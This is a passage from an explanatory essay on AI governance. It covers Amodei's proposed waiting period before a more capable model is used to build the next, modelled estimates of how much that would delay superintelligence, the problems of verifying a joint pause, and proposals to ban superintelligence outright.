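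Three days after Leicht's essay appeared, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane also announced the company's support for four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse. That partly answers Leicht's criticism, although all four bills had already passed the legislature and needed only the governor's signature.

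In 2023, Amodei saw little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now thinks current models are good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His September plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

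### What a waiting period would buy

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

If each generation of AI normally takes *g* days to build and has to wait *w* days before working on the next, a cycle takes at most *g* + *w* days. A 60-day wait could lengthen a 180-day cycle to 240 days, an increase of a third, and a 10-day cycle to 70 days, seven times its original length. The wait would therefore have the largest proportional effect if self-improvement became very fast, which is when institutions would most need the extra time.

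The actual delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's model of take-off, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
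|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they are not independent, and Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain. They may also be too high. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, but Amodei's rule covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

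A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. It is also less than a quarter of the 18 months that most measures in the SAFE AI Act would need before they started. A waiting period could ease an overload, but institutions would need to have tests and staff ready to use the time.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes this as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals, though Amodei says the wait may get longer. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In Häggström's view, Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to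 stop.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's modeling suggests that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But the company moved staff to security and monitoring in the meantime, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. So even a short delay can be useful if people have specific work to do during it.

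### Stopping together

Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

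They disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, the United States might be able to slow down and stay ahead. Lifland thinks the research will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, which would make an agreement necessary. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who helped write both *AI 2027* and its successor, says development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

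Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A joint pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic could stop alone immediately, but the main effect would be to put another company in the lead.

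Some sceptics doubt Anthropic's motives. Scientific American notes that the company's June statement came days after it confidentially filed to go public, and that such warnings can look like business strategy. But the problem of verification would be the same whoever raised it.

Companies can hide a training run more easily than a government can hide a missile silo, and the chips used for training also have many ordinary uses. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a secret project. A project that takes two years has about an 8% chance of going undetected, but one that takes three months has a 73% chance. Inspectors would therefore have to find projects quickly.

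Their job would also get harder. If algorithms keep getting about three times more efficient each year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today will need only about 1,200 in four years. A pause that also stopped research on efficiency would slow these gains, but research can be even easier to hide than a data centre. Anthropic points out that governments have verified arms treaties before, though building the systems and trust to do so took decades.

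### Prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to ban superintelligence. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. By September he was urging governments not to wait for "another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, suggests that Britain ban the development of superintelligence at home, then build an international coalition to ban it worldwide.

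The appeal to a shared interest works only if governments believe nobody could control a superintelligence. A government that expected to control its own might want one, or fear that a rival did. Even a ban that nearly everyone supports can fail without inspections. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had none, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly building a huge weapons programme.

According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation objects on different grounds, asking how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without building it. If the ban was to end once superintelligence was proved safe, governments would need an official place to build it. That would give sole control of it to bodies that already have armies and police, which Ball calls "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". A permanent ban would avoid this, but people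 would lose the benefits for good. Even a delay in medical progress can be fatal, as it was for Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about drastic measures applies more strongly to a ban than to a short wait. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, a 60-day wait would do fairly little harm. A ban on superintelligence could do more, even if there were no superintelligence to ban, because inspectors could not safely wait until a system was already superintelligent. They would have to stop development at some lower level, and the lower that level, the more useful advanced AI they would prevent.

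Of these remedies, prohibition answers the ability reading most directly. If no institution could understand or match a superintelligence, extra staff and a few more months would not help, and the only safe course might be not to build one. But a worldwide ban would need inspectors who could enter data centres in every major country and shut them down, and no international body has ever had those powers.
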